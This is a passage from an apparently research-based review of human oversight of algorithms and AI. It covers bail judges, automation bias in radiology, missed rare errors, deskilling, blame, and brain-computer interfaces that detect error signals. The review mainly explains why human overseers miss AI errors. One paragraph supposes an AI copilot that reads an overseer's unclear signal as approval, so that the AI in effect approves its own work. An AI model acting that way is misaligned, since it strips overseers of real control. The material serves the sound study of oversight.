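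Judges may also follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studied bail decisions made with and without recommendations. Recommendations for leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, perhaps because they made a release that went wrong less damaging to the judge. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Rates of new arrests and missed court dates changed little. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) finds that, across the wider literature, AI aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

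### Whether overseers remove or add discrimination

Courts also keep judges in charge of risk scores to protect defendants from unfair treatment. This may have partly worked in Dane County. The algorithm did not use race or gender, but on its own it would have imposed significantly more needless cash bail on non-white people than the commissioner did. The result for white people was unclear. This does not prove that non-white people benefited more from having a human decide, since one group can show a significant result and another an unclear one even when the true effects are equal.

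In the city study, the effect of human review on fairness depended on the judge. The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy also beat it on fairness. The weaker judges added the kind of bias that human review is meant to remove. In the survey, they reported giving far more weight to demographic factors such as race in cash bail decisions than the better judges did. After a violent arrest in another case, they also reacted most strongly towards defendants who resembled the people usually arrested for such crimes.

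Findings from other public services are also mixed. Some studies have found that child welfare caseworkers' overrides of an algorithm may reduce racial disparities and improve accuracy, while others found that judges' overrides can disadvantage Black or older defendants. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which managers who often overruled an algorithm's hiring recommendations ended up with worse employees. Institutions therefore cannot assume that a human reviewer will make an algorithm fairer, and need to compare each group's outcomes with and without the overrides.

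### Conditions that favour human review

How an institution divides work between people and AI seems to matter. MASAI used AI to direct the radiologists' attention, while most of the less successful arrangements asked a person to weigh the AI's answer against their own. Similarly, in a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), letting the AI decide some cases and people decide the others was valuable, but also showing people the AI's predictions added almost nothing. Still, breast screening had other advantages over bail hearings, including a tool that predicted well and a decision that could change the outcome. Nobody has tested whether the bail score would have improved decisions if the work had been divided better.

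Private information helps only if the person can tell which parts of it are relevant. Contextual information improved the radiologists' performance and helped the best judges beat the algorithm. The weaker judges had the same information in their reports, but they gave too little weight to aggravating factors noted by pretrial officers, such as a threat to the community. These factors appeared in about 10% of cases and predicted misconduct well. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which facts to focus on.

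More time does not guarantee better use of AI. The good and bad judges in the city worked under the same conditions. Bail hearings usually lasted less than five minutes, and judges had generally decided beforehand by reading the report. Physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial spent about nine minutes on each case with or without the model, and still gained little from it. These comparisons do not rule out a benefit from extra time, because no study gave some professionals more time per case than others.

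Another likely advantage of medicine over bail is feedback, which may help people learn when to trust an AI. Radiologists can eventually find out about many of their errors, both missed disease and false alarms. Judges can learn that someone they released committed a crime, but never that someone they detained would have been harmless. A judge who learns only from visible mistakes will tend to become harsher, and the selective-labels problem hides the needless detentions that result.

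Courts could try to correct this by estimating each judge's performance, as Angelova and colleagues did. But even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, their estimates were generally too imprecise to identify which judges were in the successful 10%.

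## Why do people miss a machine's errors?

Overseers miss many errors even when their only task is to check for them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. If they had changed every rating they disagreed with, they would have improved the ratings of an AI that was less than about 81% accurate but worsened those of a more accurate one.

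Noticing an error did not always affect what the experts did next, either. They revised their own ratings about as often after a wrong AI output (21%) as after a correct one (17%).

### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong suggestion, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. Ben Green makes this distinction in a passage quoted in *Streamlining Software Reviews* (2024).

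In the best-known radiology experiment on this question, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast images, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

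| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The harm from wrong suggestions is smaller than the gap between the columns, because the gap also includes the help from right ones. According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, Dratsch and colleagues did not test the radiologists without AI, so the results don't separate the two effects. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated half of the mammograms correctly by themselves, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 30 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by 30.

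A newer study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), used a commercial tool and did measure unaided reading. Ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. On the 14 cancers that the tool had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The additional misses were errors of omission.

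But the readers did not simply copy the tool, since their specificity rose from 21% to 39% on the 14 healthy cases that it wrongly marked. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one healthy mammogram that six of the 10 readers marked as suspicious without AI and only two marked with it, although the tool displayed three prompts, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. These low scores may have reassured the readers. They seem to have needed more evidence to call a woman back when the tool was on, which would explain both the missed cancers and the avoided false alarms.

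All the readers did the unaided round first, so practice or a change in mood between rounds could explain part of the difference. Taib and colleagues also chose the cases so that the tool would be wrong on nearly half of them.

Anchoring, in which the first answer a person sees influences their later judgement, may explain why other studies found much smaller effects. In the clinical data that Campagner and colleagues analysed, clinicians who had already made a correct diagnosis seldom abandoned it for the AI's wrong one. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports a radiography experiment that also recorded people's answers before and after they saw the AI's. Wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, and correct feedback raised it by 13.4. Some designers hide the AI's answer at first, partly to anchor people to their own, but this may not be enough.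 AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* describes a study in Milan in which radiologists followed deliberately wrong recommendations in about a third of cases.

Many experiments now show that wrong suggestions mislead clinicians. The size of the effect is much less certain, because most of the studies are small and few resemble ordinary work.

### Does expertise protect against automation bias?

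Experts are less likely to be misled by a machine's errors, at least when those errors are false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries) with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, the share of readings rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. In the radiography experiment, wrong feedback also reduced students' accuracy by twice as much as it did for participants overall.

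Experts may be less well protected when the AI overlooks something than when it raises a false alarm. A radiologist can inspect a marked artery and recognise a harmless variation, but an unmarked scan gives her no particular place to look. In the UK study, experienced readers missed many of the cancers that the tool had missed, which fits this idea.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with trainee radiologists, found that misleading AI outputs nearly halved diagnostic accuracy on malignant cases among early-stage residents, while accuracy held steady among advanced residents who had completed a breast-imaging rotation. But a pilot study of mammography, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, found no significant difference in errors between more and less experienced readers. Both studies had few readers,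 so the safest conclusion is that experience usually reduces automation bias but does not reliably remove it.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

An overseer usually misses a larger share of an AI's errors when it errs once in a hundred cases than when it errs once in five. Part of the reason is that more of her suspicions are false alarms when errors are rare. If she suspects half of the AI's wrong outputs and 5% of its correct ones, about 71% of her suspicions are right at the higher error rate, but only 9% at the lower one. After enough false alarms, she will want stronger evidence before she speaks up.

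That would be sensible if all mistakes were equally bad, but missing a bleed is far worse than rechecking a healthy scan.

Experiments confirm that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. When tools were rare, people also gave up sooner on displays without one. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) describes two separate changes in how people search when targets are rare. They demand more evidence before they report a target, and they stop searching earlier.

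Professionals show the same effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped test cases into the normal work of expert mammographers, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. The mammographers missed 30% of the cancers there, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists replications by other researchers with baggage scans, skin lesions and road hazards. This is among the best-replicated mechanisms that could make overseers miss errors. Extending it from rare targets to rare AI errors is still an inference, though a fairly safe one.

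Whether people catch an error depends on how rare that kind of error is, as well as on the overall error rate. In an airport-screening game, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. An overseer may therefore become good at catching an AI's common mistakes and still miss rare ones, which weakens Licklider's case for leaving very unlikely situations to people.

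Some researchers blame haste or inattention more than strictness. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that many misses were hasty responses, and that people rarely missed targets if they could correct their last answer. But in later experiments with realistic X-rays of luggage, letting people correct an answer did not eliminate the effect of rarity. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses to lapses of attention, based on a study of 60 people.

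Attention also fades during a task. In classic vigilance experiments, which followed wartime problems with radar, people watched for brief signals, and their detection rate fell within about half an hour. Someone on the loop who watches a live system does similar work. A radiologist's work is less similar because, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on.

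Referral raises the proportion of errors in the cases a person sees, but this doesn't always help much. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes Jeremy Wolfe, who led the 2005 experiment, on a screening programme in which 0.4% of women have cancer. If an AI removed half of the cases, the rate among the rest would still be only 0.8%.

### Taking over suddenly

A person who takes over from a failing system needs to know what is happening. Mica Endsley, an American human-factors researcher, calls this situation awareness and defines it as perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and anticipating what will happen next.

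Someone who does a task by hand keeps their knowledge of the situation up to date because each step depends on it, while someone who only monitors a machine can go for hours without needing it. In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions with the help of a computer program that then failed. People who had worked with full automation had understood the situation less well than those who had worked by hand, and they took longer to decide after the failure.

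Air France flight 447 is an example of a sudden handover. In June 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to fly by hand at cruising altitude with unreliable speed readings. They put the aircraft into a stall, did not recognise it, and hit the sea less than five minutes later. All 228 people on board died.

A hospital could face a slower version of this. If the head-scan tool has been sorting the queue and fails mid-shift, the radiologist may not know which of the 30 waiting patients it had ranked as urgent. Research on aircraft and cars supports the mechanism well, but it applies mainly to people on the loop, because someone who approves every case at least looks at each one.

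### Loss of skill

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a longer-term problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial control rooms and aircraft. She argued that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave the tasks they cannot automate to people. The operator has to monitor the system, which people do badly, and take over in emergencies, which requires unusual skill. But skills decline without practice. The first operators of an automated plant can rely on what they learned by running it manually, but their successors never get that experience. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, which need human intervention least often, may require the greatest investment in training.

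The most discussed evidence for this in medical AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection tool in late 2021, after which doctors used it on some days and not on others. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

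The study was observational, so something other than the tool may have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustments missed, and the doctors may have worked faster. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study lacks withdrawal times, which show how long doctors spent looking. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before they had the tool. Lost skill, different patients or a faster pace could each explain this. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

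Three months is also a short time for 19 doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular users of AI become less motivated and less focused without it. A randomised experiment with a reading task, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), shows how quickly this can happen. After researchers removed the AI, people who had used it solved 76% of the remaining problems and skipped more of them, while people who had never had it solved 89%. A loss of effort would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but either could lead a doctor to miss an adenoma.

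A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), followed one Japanese centre for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection without AI held steady overall and improved among doctors who were good at it at the start. The study was not randomised either, and its team included developers of the AI system, as the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* acknowledges.

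A letter in response, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), pointed out that, in the same data, doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the rooms without AI. The letter suggests that the tool may distract doctors with trivial growths, which would be a problem with using the AI rather than with losing it.

Bainbridge's argument is persuasive, and decades of experience in aviation support it. But very few studies have directly tested whether medical AI erodes skill, and their results conflict.

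### Distrust after a visible mistake

People can also reject an algorithm's good advice because they have seen the algorithm make mistakes. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In their experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. Participants lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

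Radiology societies now list this aversion alongside automation bias in their joint guidance, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*. The aversion leads people to override correct outputs. For example, a radiologist who sees a 98% accurate tool miss an obvious bleed may start to doubt all of its answers.

People are not consistently averse to algorithms. In 2019, Jennifer Logg and her co-authors found that ordinary people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Experienced professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight, which made them less accurate. The confidence that helps an expert reject a false alarm can also lead her to reject a correct warning. The clinicians in Campagner and colleagues' data and most of the judges studied by Angelova and colleagues did worse than the machine because they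 overruled it too readily or in the wrong cases, which automation bias cannot explain. An organisation that assumes its staff trust AI too much may therefore make matters worse by urging them to be sceptical.

### What it costs to disagree

An overseer may suspect an error and still let it pass, because accepting an output often takes one click while overriding it takes time and an explanation. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of experts 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Under such a deadline, stopping to correct one answer leaves less time for the others.

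Blame is uneven too. If the radiologist accepts a wrong "no bleed", she shares the mistake with the tool. If she overrules a correct answer, the mistake is hers alone, and the record shows that she had better advice. Suppose a missed bleed is 20 times as bad for the hospital as an unnecessary second scan. The hospital should want her to override "no bleed" whenever she thinks the chance of a bleed is above about 5%. But suppose that for her, a shared miss is only twice as bad as a needless override, and any override also involves paperwork that is half as bad as the blame for a needless one. She will then override only if she thinks the chance is above 50%. When her estimate is between 5% and 50%, she won't report her suspicion, even though she has noticed the problem and is acting reasonably.

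Albright's bail study offers some field evidence for this, because judges became more lenient in marginal cases when a recommendation shielded them from blame. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, a laboratory study, found that an unequal distribution of rewards improved the detection of rare targets, although rarity still had a stronger effect than reward. Researchers know much less about how paperwork and blame affect overseers at work. The pressure is probably greatest where requests are frequent, as when an AI agent asks for approval at every step.

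### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an American anthropologist, argued in a 2019 article that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame, even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. She called the operator's position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases was the crash of Air France 447, where much of the public discussion blamed the pilots and paid less attention to how automation had shaped their training and what they could see.

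The concept comes from case studies, so nobody can say how often this happens. It also does not excuse every overseer, since some are careless. Faas and colleagues cite four conditions for effective oversight, from Sterz and co-authors, that help to show when the overseer is at fault. The overseer must have the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise the risk, control over their own actions (they are not exhausted, for example), and the intention to do the job properly. Only the last depends mainly on the overseer. A radiologist who has 15 seconds per scan and no information about where the tool fails does not meet the second condition, even if her contract makes her responsible.

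Misplaced blame also makes future errors more likely. If a hospital wrongly blames a radiologist for a missed bleed, it may retrain or replace her and leave the tool, the workload and the screen design unchanged. The next radiologist will face the same conditions and probably miss the same kind of error.

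## What can brain signals tell a machine?

An overseer who suspects an error may let it pass because objecting takes time or invites blame. A brain-computer interface (BCI), which measures brain activity and turns it into computer input, could in principle detect her suspicion. Current systems can detect intended movements, rough changes in attention and workload, and a brief reaction to a mistake. But they often misread these signals, and that reaction doesn't appear if the person hasn't noticed the mistake.

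### From electrode to output

Most BCI research on healthy people uses EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. *Neurotechnologies for Human Cognitive Augmentation* (Cinel, Valeriani and Poli, 2019) describes EEG as cheap, portable and very good at showing when brain activity happens, but poor at showing where. The skull and scalp distort the signal, and activity deep in the brain hardly registers. Surgeons can instead place electrodes on the brain's surface, or insert needle-shaped ones that each record one or a few neurons. These give a much cleaner signal, but they cover only a small part of the brain and carry the risks of surgery.

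A robot experiment from 2017 illustrates the remaining steps. Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues, in *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals*, had people watch a robot called Baxter reach for one of two objects. If the person's EEG showed a reaction to a mistake, Baxter was to switch to the other object. On each attempt, the system did the following:

1. It recorded 48 electrodes 256 times a second. A switch under Baxter's arm marked the instant the arm moved, and the system kept the next 800 milliseconds.
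2. It filtered out very slow and very fast changes and subtracted the average of all the electrodes, which removed noise common to them. It then kept only the nine electrodes over the centre of the head, where the reaction is concentrated and where blinks and muscle movements interfere less.
3. It reduced the recording to 199 numbers, called features. Most described how the electrodes' signals varied together. Nine described whether each electrode's trace looked more like the person's average response to a wrong choice or to a right one.
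4. A classifier, here a linear formula, combined the features into one score.
5. If the score passed a threshold, Baxter switched objects. The calculation took 10 to 30 milliseconds.

The classifier needed examples from the person wearing the cap, because brain signals differ between people. The first 50 attempts, which took nine minutes, supplied them. The threshold balanced missed errors against false alarms by minimising

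√[0.7 × (1 − sensitivity)² + 0.3 × (1 − specificity)²],

where sensitivity is the share of Baxter's wrong choices that the system detected and specificity is the share of right choices that it left alone. Salazar-Gomez and colleagues gave sensitivity more weight because a robot's uncorrected error could injure someone.

### Commands and states

An active BCI carries commands that the person produces on purpose. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a 2025 review, describes a small drone that people steered by imagining movements. They controlled one direction of flight by imagining moving the left or right hand, and another by imagining moving both hands or by resting. Other active systems detect the brain's response to a flickering light that the person chooses to look at.

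A passive BCI reads a state that the person is not trying to communicate, such as workload, attention or confidence. *Passive Brain-Computer Interfaces for Enhanced Human-Robot Interaction* summarises an experiment by Szafir and Mutlu in which a robot told students a story while a computer estimated their engagement from their EEG. Whenever the estimate fell below a threshold, the robot spoke louder, made more eye contact or nodded. These students remembered the story better than students who received the same cues at random times.

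A hospital could use a reading of attention to send a tired radiologist fewer cases, which would be better than assuming everyone tires at the same rate. But low attention does not show which of her decisions were wrong. Signals related to confidence are more specific, and some researchers use them to weight people's votes in group decisions.

### The brain's reaction to an error

Error-related potentials are the passive signals most relevant to oversight. They are brief changes in the EEG after a person makes or observes an error, and they occur without the person intending to signal it. Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy (2026), in *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, give the usual timing. After a person makes a mistake in a choice task, the voltage over the front and centre of the head dips at about 80 milliseconds, and a larger positive wave follows at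 200 to 500 milliseconds. If the person learns of a mistake only from feedback, the dip comes 200 to 300 milliseconds after the feedback appears. In the Baxter experiment, the dip came about 250 milliseconds after the arm moved.

Averaging the signal over many events makes this pattern easy to see, because unrelated brain activity cancels out. But a machine that must correct an error immediately has only one event to work with.

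Salazar-Gomez and colleagues tested 12 people, almost none of whom had used EEG before. Seven watched the robot Baxter without influencing it, and five controlled it. The analysis covers four of those five because the other had been meditating. Baxter's first choice was right 70% of the time. When the researchers later trained the classifier on each person's full session, its decisions would have given the right final choice 64% of the time, compared with 56% when they shuffled the labels at random. The classifier was therefore detecting a real signal, but Baxter would have been right more often without the corrections. The live system had fewer training examples and performed worse.

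A second reaction was easier to detect. When Baxter misread the person and did the opposite of what they wanted, the average response was about twice as large. In cases where Baxter's first choice had been correct, a classifier trained on this second reaction reached 86.5% accuracy, compared with 58.4% by chance. A robot could use this reaction to switch back, but the researchers tested this only on recordings.

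Results since then have been mixed. Achanccaray and colleagues found 13 studies that used error-related potentials in human-robot collaboration, with average detection accuracies from 54% to 87.2%. All took place in laboratories. In the study with 54% accuracy, which tested EEG detection on only two people, the robot still picked the correct target 97.3% of the time. Supervisors could also correct the robot with hand gestures, which the system read from their arm muscles, and these gestures probably account for most of the robot's success.

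### Error signals as a reward

A noisy error signal is more useful for teaching a machine than for correcting each action as it happens. In reinforcement learning, a machine tries actions and learns to prefer those that earn more reward. Suppose a detector flags 75% of wrong actions but also 20% of right ones, and the machine earns one point for each action that isn't flagged. A right action then earns a point 80% of the time and a wrong one 25% of the time. One attempt at each could mislead the machine, but after 10 attempts at each, the right action will almost always have more points.

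*Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, 2017) used error-related potentials as a robot's only reward. A person made a hand gesture, the robot moved left, right or forward, and the person's EEG showed whether this was the movement they had intended. The robot started with no information about the gestures. It received a reward of 1 if the classifier found no error-related potential and 0 if it found one. To save time, the researchers trained the classifier while people only watched a robot, then used it while people gestured to the robot.

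Seven people interacted with a simulated robot and seven with a real one. The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on wrong actions and on right ones, was 91% with the simulated robot and 90% with the real one. People working with the real robot chose their own gestures, and the robot still learned what the gestures meant. This is some of the best evidence for the method, although the robot had only three possible actions.

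Researchers next tried to make the signal work across tasks. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), Xu, Agarwal and colleagues trained a detector on EEG recordings of people watching one computer game, then used it on other games without retraining. They report that the feedback sped up reinforcement learning in tests with real users.

A weak brain signal can limit what the machine learns. *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, a 2022 review, describes a rehabilitation system that learned to recognise which hand movement a person intended. Over four sessions, its accuracy rose from chance towards that of its error detector, which was 68.8% accurate for people without an injury and 64.2% accurate for people with a spinal cord injury.

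Newer work applies the method to harder tasks, but with less human involvement than "feedback" might imply. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, trained a simulated arm to pick up a can and carry it past obstacles. The reward at each step included 1 − p, where p was the classifier's estimated probability of an error-related potential. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts. It never succeeded when it was only rewarded for finishing and penalized for collisions, and it succeeded in 54% of attempts when engineers also rewarded it for staying close to a planned path.

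However, the EEG came from an existing dataset in which 12 people had watched a different robot. Nobody watched the simulated arm, so the recordings could not contain reactions to it, and the simulation must have matched them to the arm's actions some other way. The experiment therefore suggests that a machine can learn from a signal this noisy, but it is not evidence that a person watching the arm would have produced that signal. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) reports faster learning with a seven-jointed arm, also using classifiers trained in advance. The final success rate was only sometimes higher than without brain signals, and it depended on how much weight the signals received.

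### What happens when errors are rare

Researchers make errors common in experiments so that they have enough to study. In most of the studies that Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed, researchers had the robot make mistakes in 20% to 35% of trials. An AI system in use should err much less often, so a larger share of the alarms would be false. The table shows how a detector that catches 75% of errors and wrongly flags 20% of correct outputs would perform on 2,000 outputs.

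| | AI wrong in 30% of cases | AI wrong in 5% of cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong outputs | 600 | 100 |
| Wrong outputs flagged | 450 | 75 |
| Correct outputs flagged | 280 | 380 |
| Share of alarms that mark a real error | 62% | 16% |
| Accuracy if the system reverses every flagged yes/no answer | 78.5%, up from 70% | 80%, down from 95% |

The detector that improves the poor AI makes the good one less accurate. Its hit rate is 3.75 times its false-alarm rate, but for an AI with 95% accuracy, reversing the flagged answers corrects more than it spoils only if that ratio is above 19. Even a detector with 91% hits and 9% false alarms, which would match the balanced accuracy in the 2017 gesture experiment, would be right in only about a third of its alarms for such an AI.

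An alarm could instead prompt a second look. With the 95% accurate AI, someone would recheck 455 outputs to find 75 errors, or about six outputs per error. That may be worthwhile if the errors are serious and rechecking is quick, as long as the overseer doesn't learn to ignore the alarms.

### Errors that the person misses

An error-related potential shows that a person noticed an error. If a radiologist misses the bleed on a scan and agrees with the tool's wrong "no bleed", her brain won't produce this signal. Experiments usually avoid this problem by giving people the answer. A light showed people watching the Baxter robot which object was correct before the arm moved. In *Evaluating robotic actions*, people without medical training watched a surgical robot and could not easily judge details such as the pressure it applied, so lights along the tissue showed them when an action was poor.

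The detection rates from such experiments therefore apply only to errors that people notice. If an overseer notices half of the 100 errors made by the 95% accurate AI, the detector would flag about 38 of the 50 she noticed and, by false alarm, about 10 of the 50 she missed. More than half of the errors would pass without an alarm, and only 11% of the alarms would mark a real error.

The conditions of oversight may weaken the signal further, since many overseers are either busy or bored. Achanccaray and colleagues describe an experiment in which people steered a robot arm while doing mental arithmetic. The participants' error-related potentials were smaller when the arithmetic was harder. In another experiment, people helped a robot through a large virtual maze, and the signal shrank in those who grew bored. Yasuhara and Nambu (2025) point out in *Error-related potentials during multitasking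 involving sensorimotor control* that the effects of such conditions are still poorly understood, especially when people do two things at once.

Timing is another obstacle outside the laboratory. The Baxter system needed a mechanical switch to signal exactly when to look for a reaction. A radiologist may see a problem two seconds or 40 seconds after opening a scan, and the computer has no signal for when that happens.

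A person who has noticed an error could press a button, which is far more reliable than reading her brain signals. Brain signals would need some other advantage, which may be speed. In a study of simulated robot accidents, such as a dropped object, a 250-millisecond window of EEG worked best, which might allow an emergency stop before a person could move a hand. But the analysis used recordings, and the participants had no experience with robots.

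A machine could also use brain signals to record suspicions that overseers do not report. No experiment described here tested this use. But if managers could see from such a record that a radiologist's brain reacted to an output she then approved, they could blame her for ignoring a signal that is usually a false alarm.

### When an AI interprets the command

AI can make up for a noisy brain signal by working out what the person is trying to do. Engineers call this shared control. A person might supply a rough direction while software recognises the objects on a table, infers which one the person wants, and guides a robotic arm to it.

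Jonathan Kao's group at the University of California, Los Angeles tested such an "AI copilot" with EEG. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that four people took part, one of them paralysed from the waist down. They moved a cursor to eight targets and used a robotic arm to move four blocks to set positions. Everyone was significantly faster with the copilot. The paralysed participant could complete the block task only with the copilot, and took about six and a half minutes.

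The patient's cursor control also improved almost fourfold, according to Eduardo Fernández, a biomedical engineer quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025). Fernández, who was not involved in the study, calls it a preliminary proof of concept and points out that it included only one patient and did not test everyday activities.

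He also says that the AI helps without taking control away from the user. Whether it does depends on what happens when the AI's guess and the brain signal conflict. Suppose a person wants one of two cups, and the brain signal alone makes the left cup 60% likely. The AI assigns the right cup an 80% probability, based on the camera and the person's habits. If it combines the two by Bayes' rule, the weights are 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for the left cup and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for the right. The right cup is then 73% likely, so the arm moves towards it. This corrects a bad reading if the person wanted the right cup, but overrides their choice if they wanted the left one.

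Any system that infers goals can make the same mistake, though this example is an illustration and not the UCLA group's method. The UCLA tasks could reveal little about this mistake because the researchers had told participants which targets to reach. People may also value control for its own sake. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* notes that highly autonomous systems can outperform direct brain control, yet users preferred more control.

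The decision remains the person's if they can see which goal the AI has inferred and stop it before the action has consequences. This is fairly easy when a slow robotic arm is reaching for a cup. It would be harder if an overseer used a copilot to approve or reject an AI's decisions. If the copilot treated approval as more likely whenever the AI rated its own decision correct, it would tend to read an unclear signal from the overseer as approval, and the AI would in effect be approving its own work.

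### Implants in 2026

Implants avoid much of the noise that limits EEG, and they have started to move from small studies into medical care. In March 2026, China's medical regulator approved NEO, a coin-sized implant from the Shanghai company Neuracle, for people with spinal cord injuries in the neck. Its eight sensors rest on the membrane around the brain, and it controls an air-powered glove that restores some hand movement. *China's First Commercial Brain Implant Shows Why Neurotechnology Needs Governance* (Dhawan, 2026) describes it as the first invasive BCI for movement that any country has approved for routine use outside a trial. China's health insurance agency gave it a billing code within 48 hours of the approval.

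American companies are at an earlier stage. Alexander (2026) reports in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* that the most advanced developers are moving from feasibility studies to pivotal trials, the large studies regulators use to decide on approval. On 25 November 2026, Elon Musk's Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial. The trial will test whether people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, can operate digital devices with its brain implant, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026).

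Silverman (2026) stresses in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the permission covers the trial, not the sale of the implant. Neuralink has reported more than 30 participants so far. Musk had promised "high-volume production" for 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk*, but Neuralink is still running a small research programme.

Implants can also detect some errors. In a 2026 study, *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity*, a classifier used activity in people's motor cortex to recognise when a movement they were controlling was going wrong, apparently sometimes before it had visibly gone off course. The system then damped the movement, and people succeeded more often and found the task easier. The benefit was largest when their control was poor to begin with. But these errors were departures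 from what the person intended, and brain signals are the best source of information about a person's intentions, not about whether an AI's diagnosis is correct.

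## Do brain signals improve decisions made by people and AI together?

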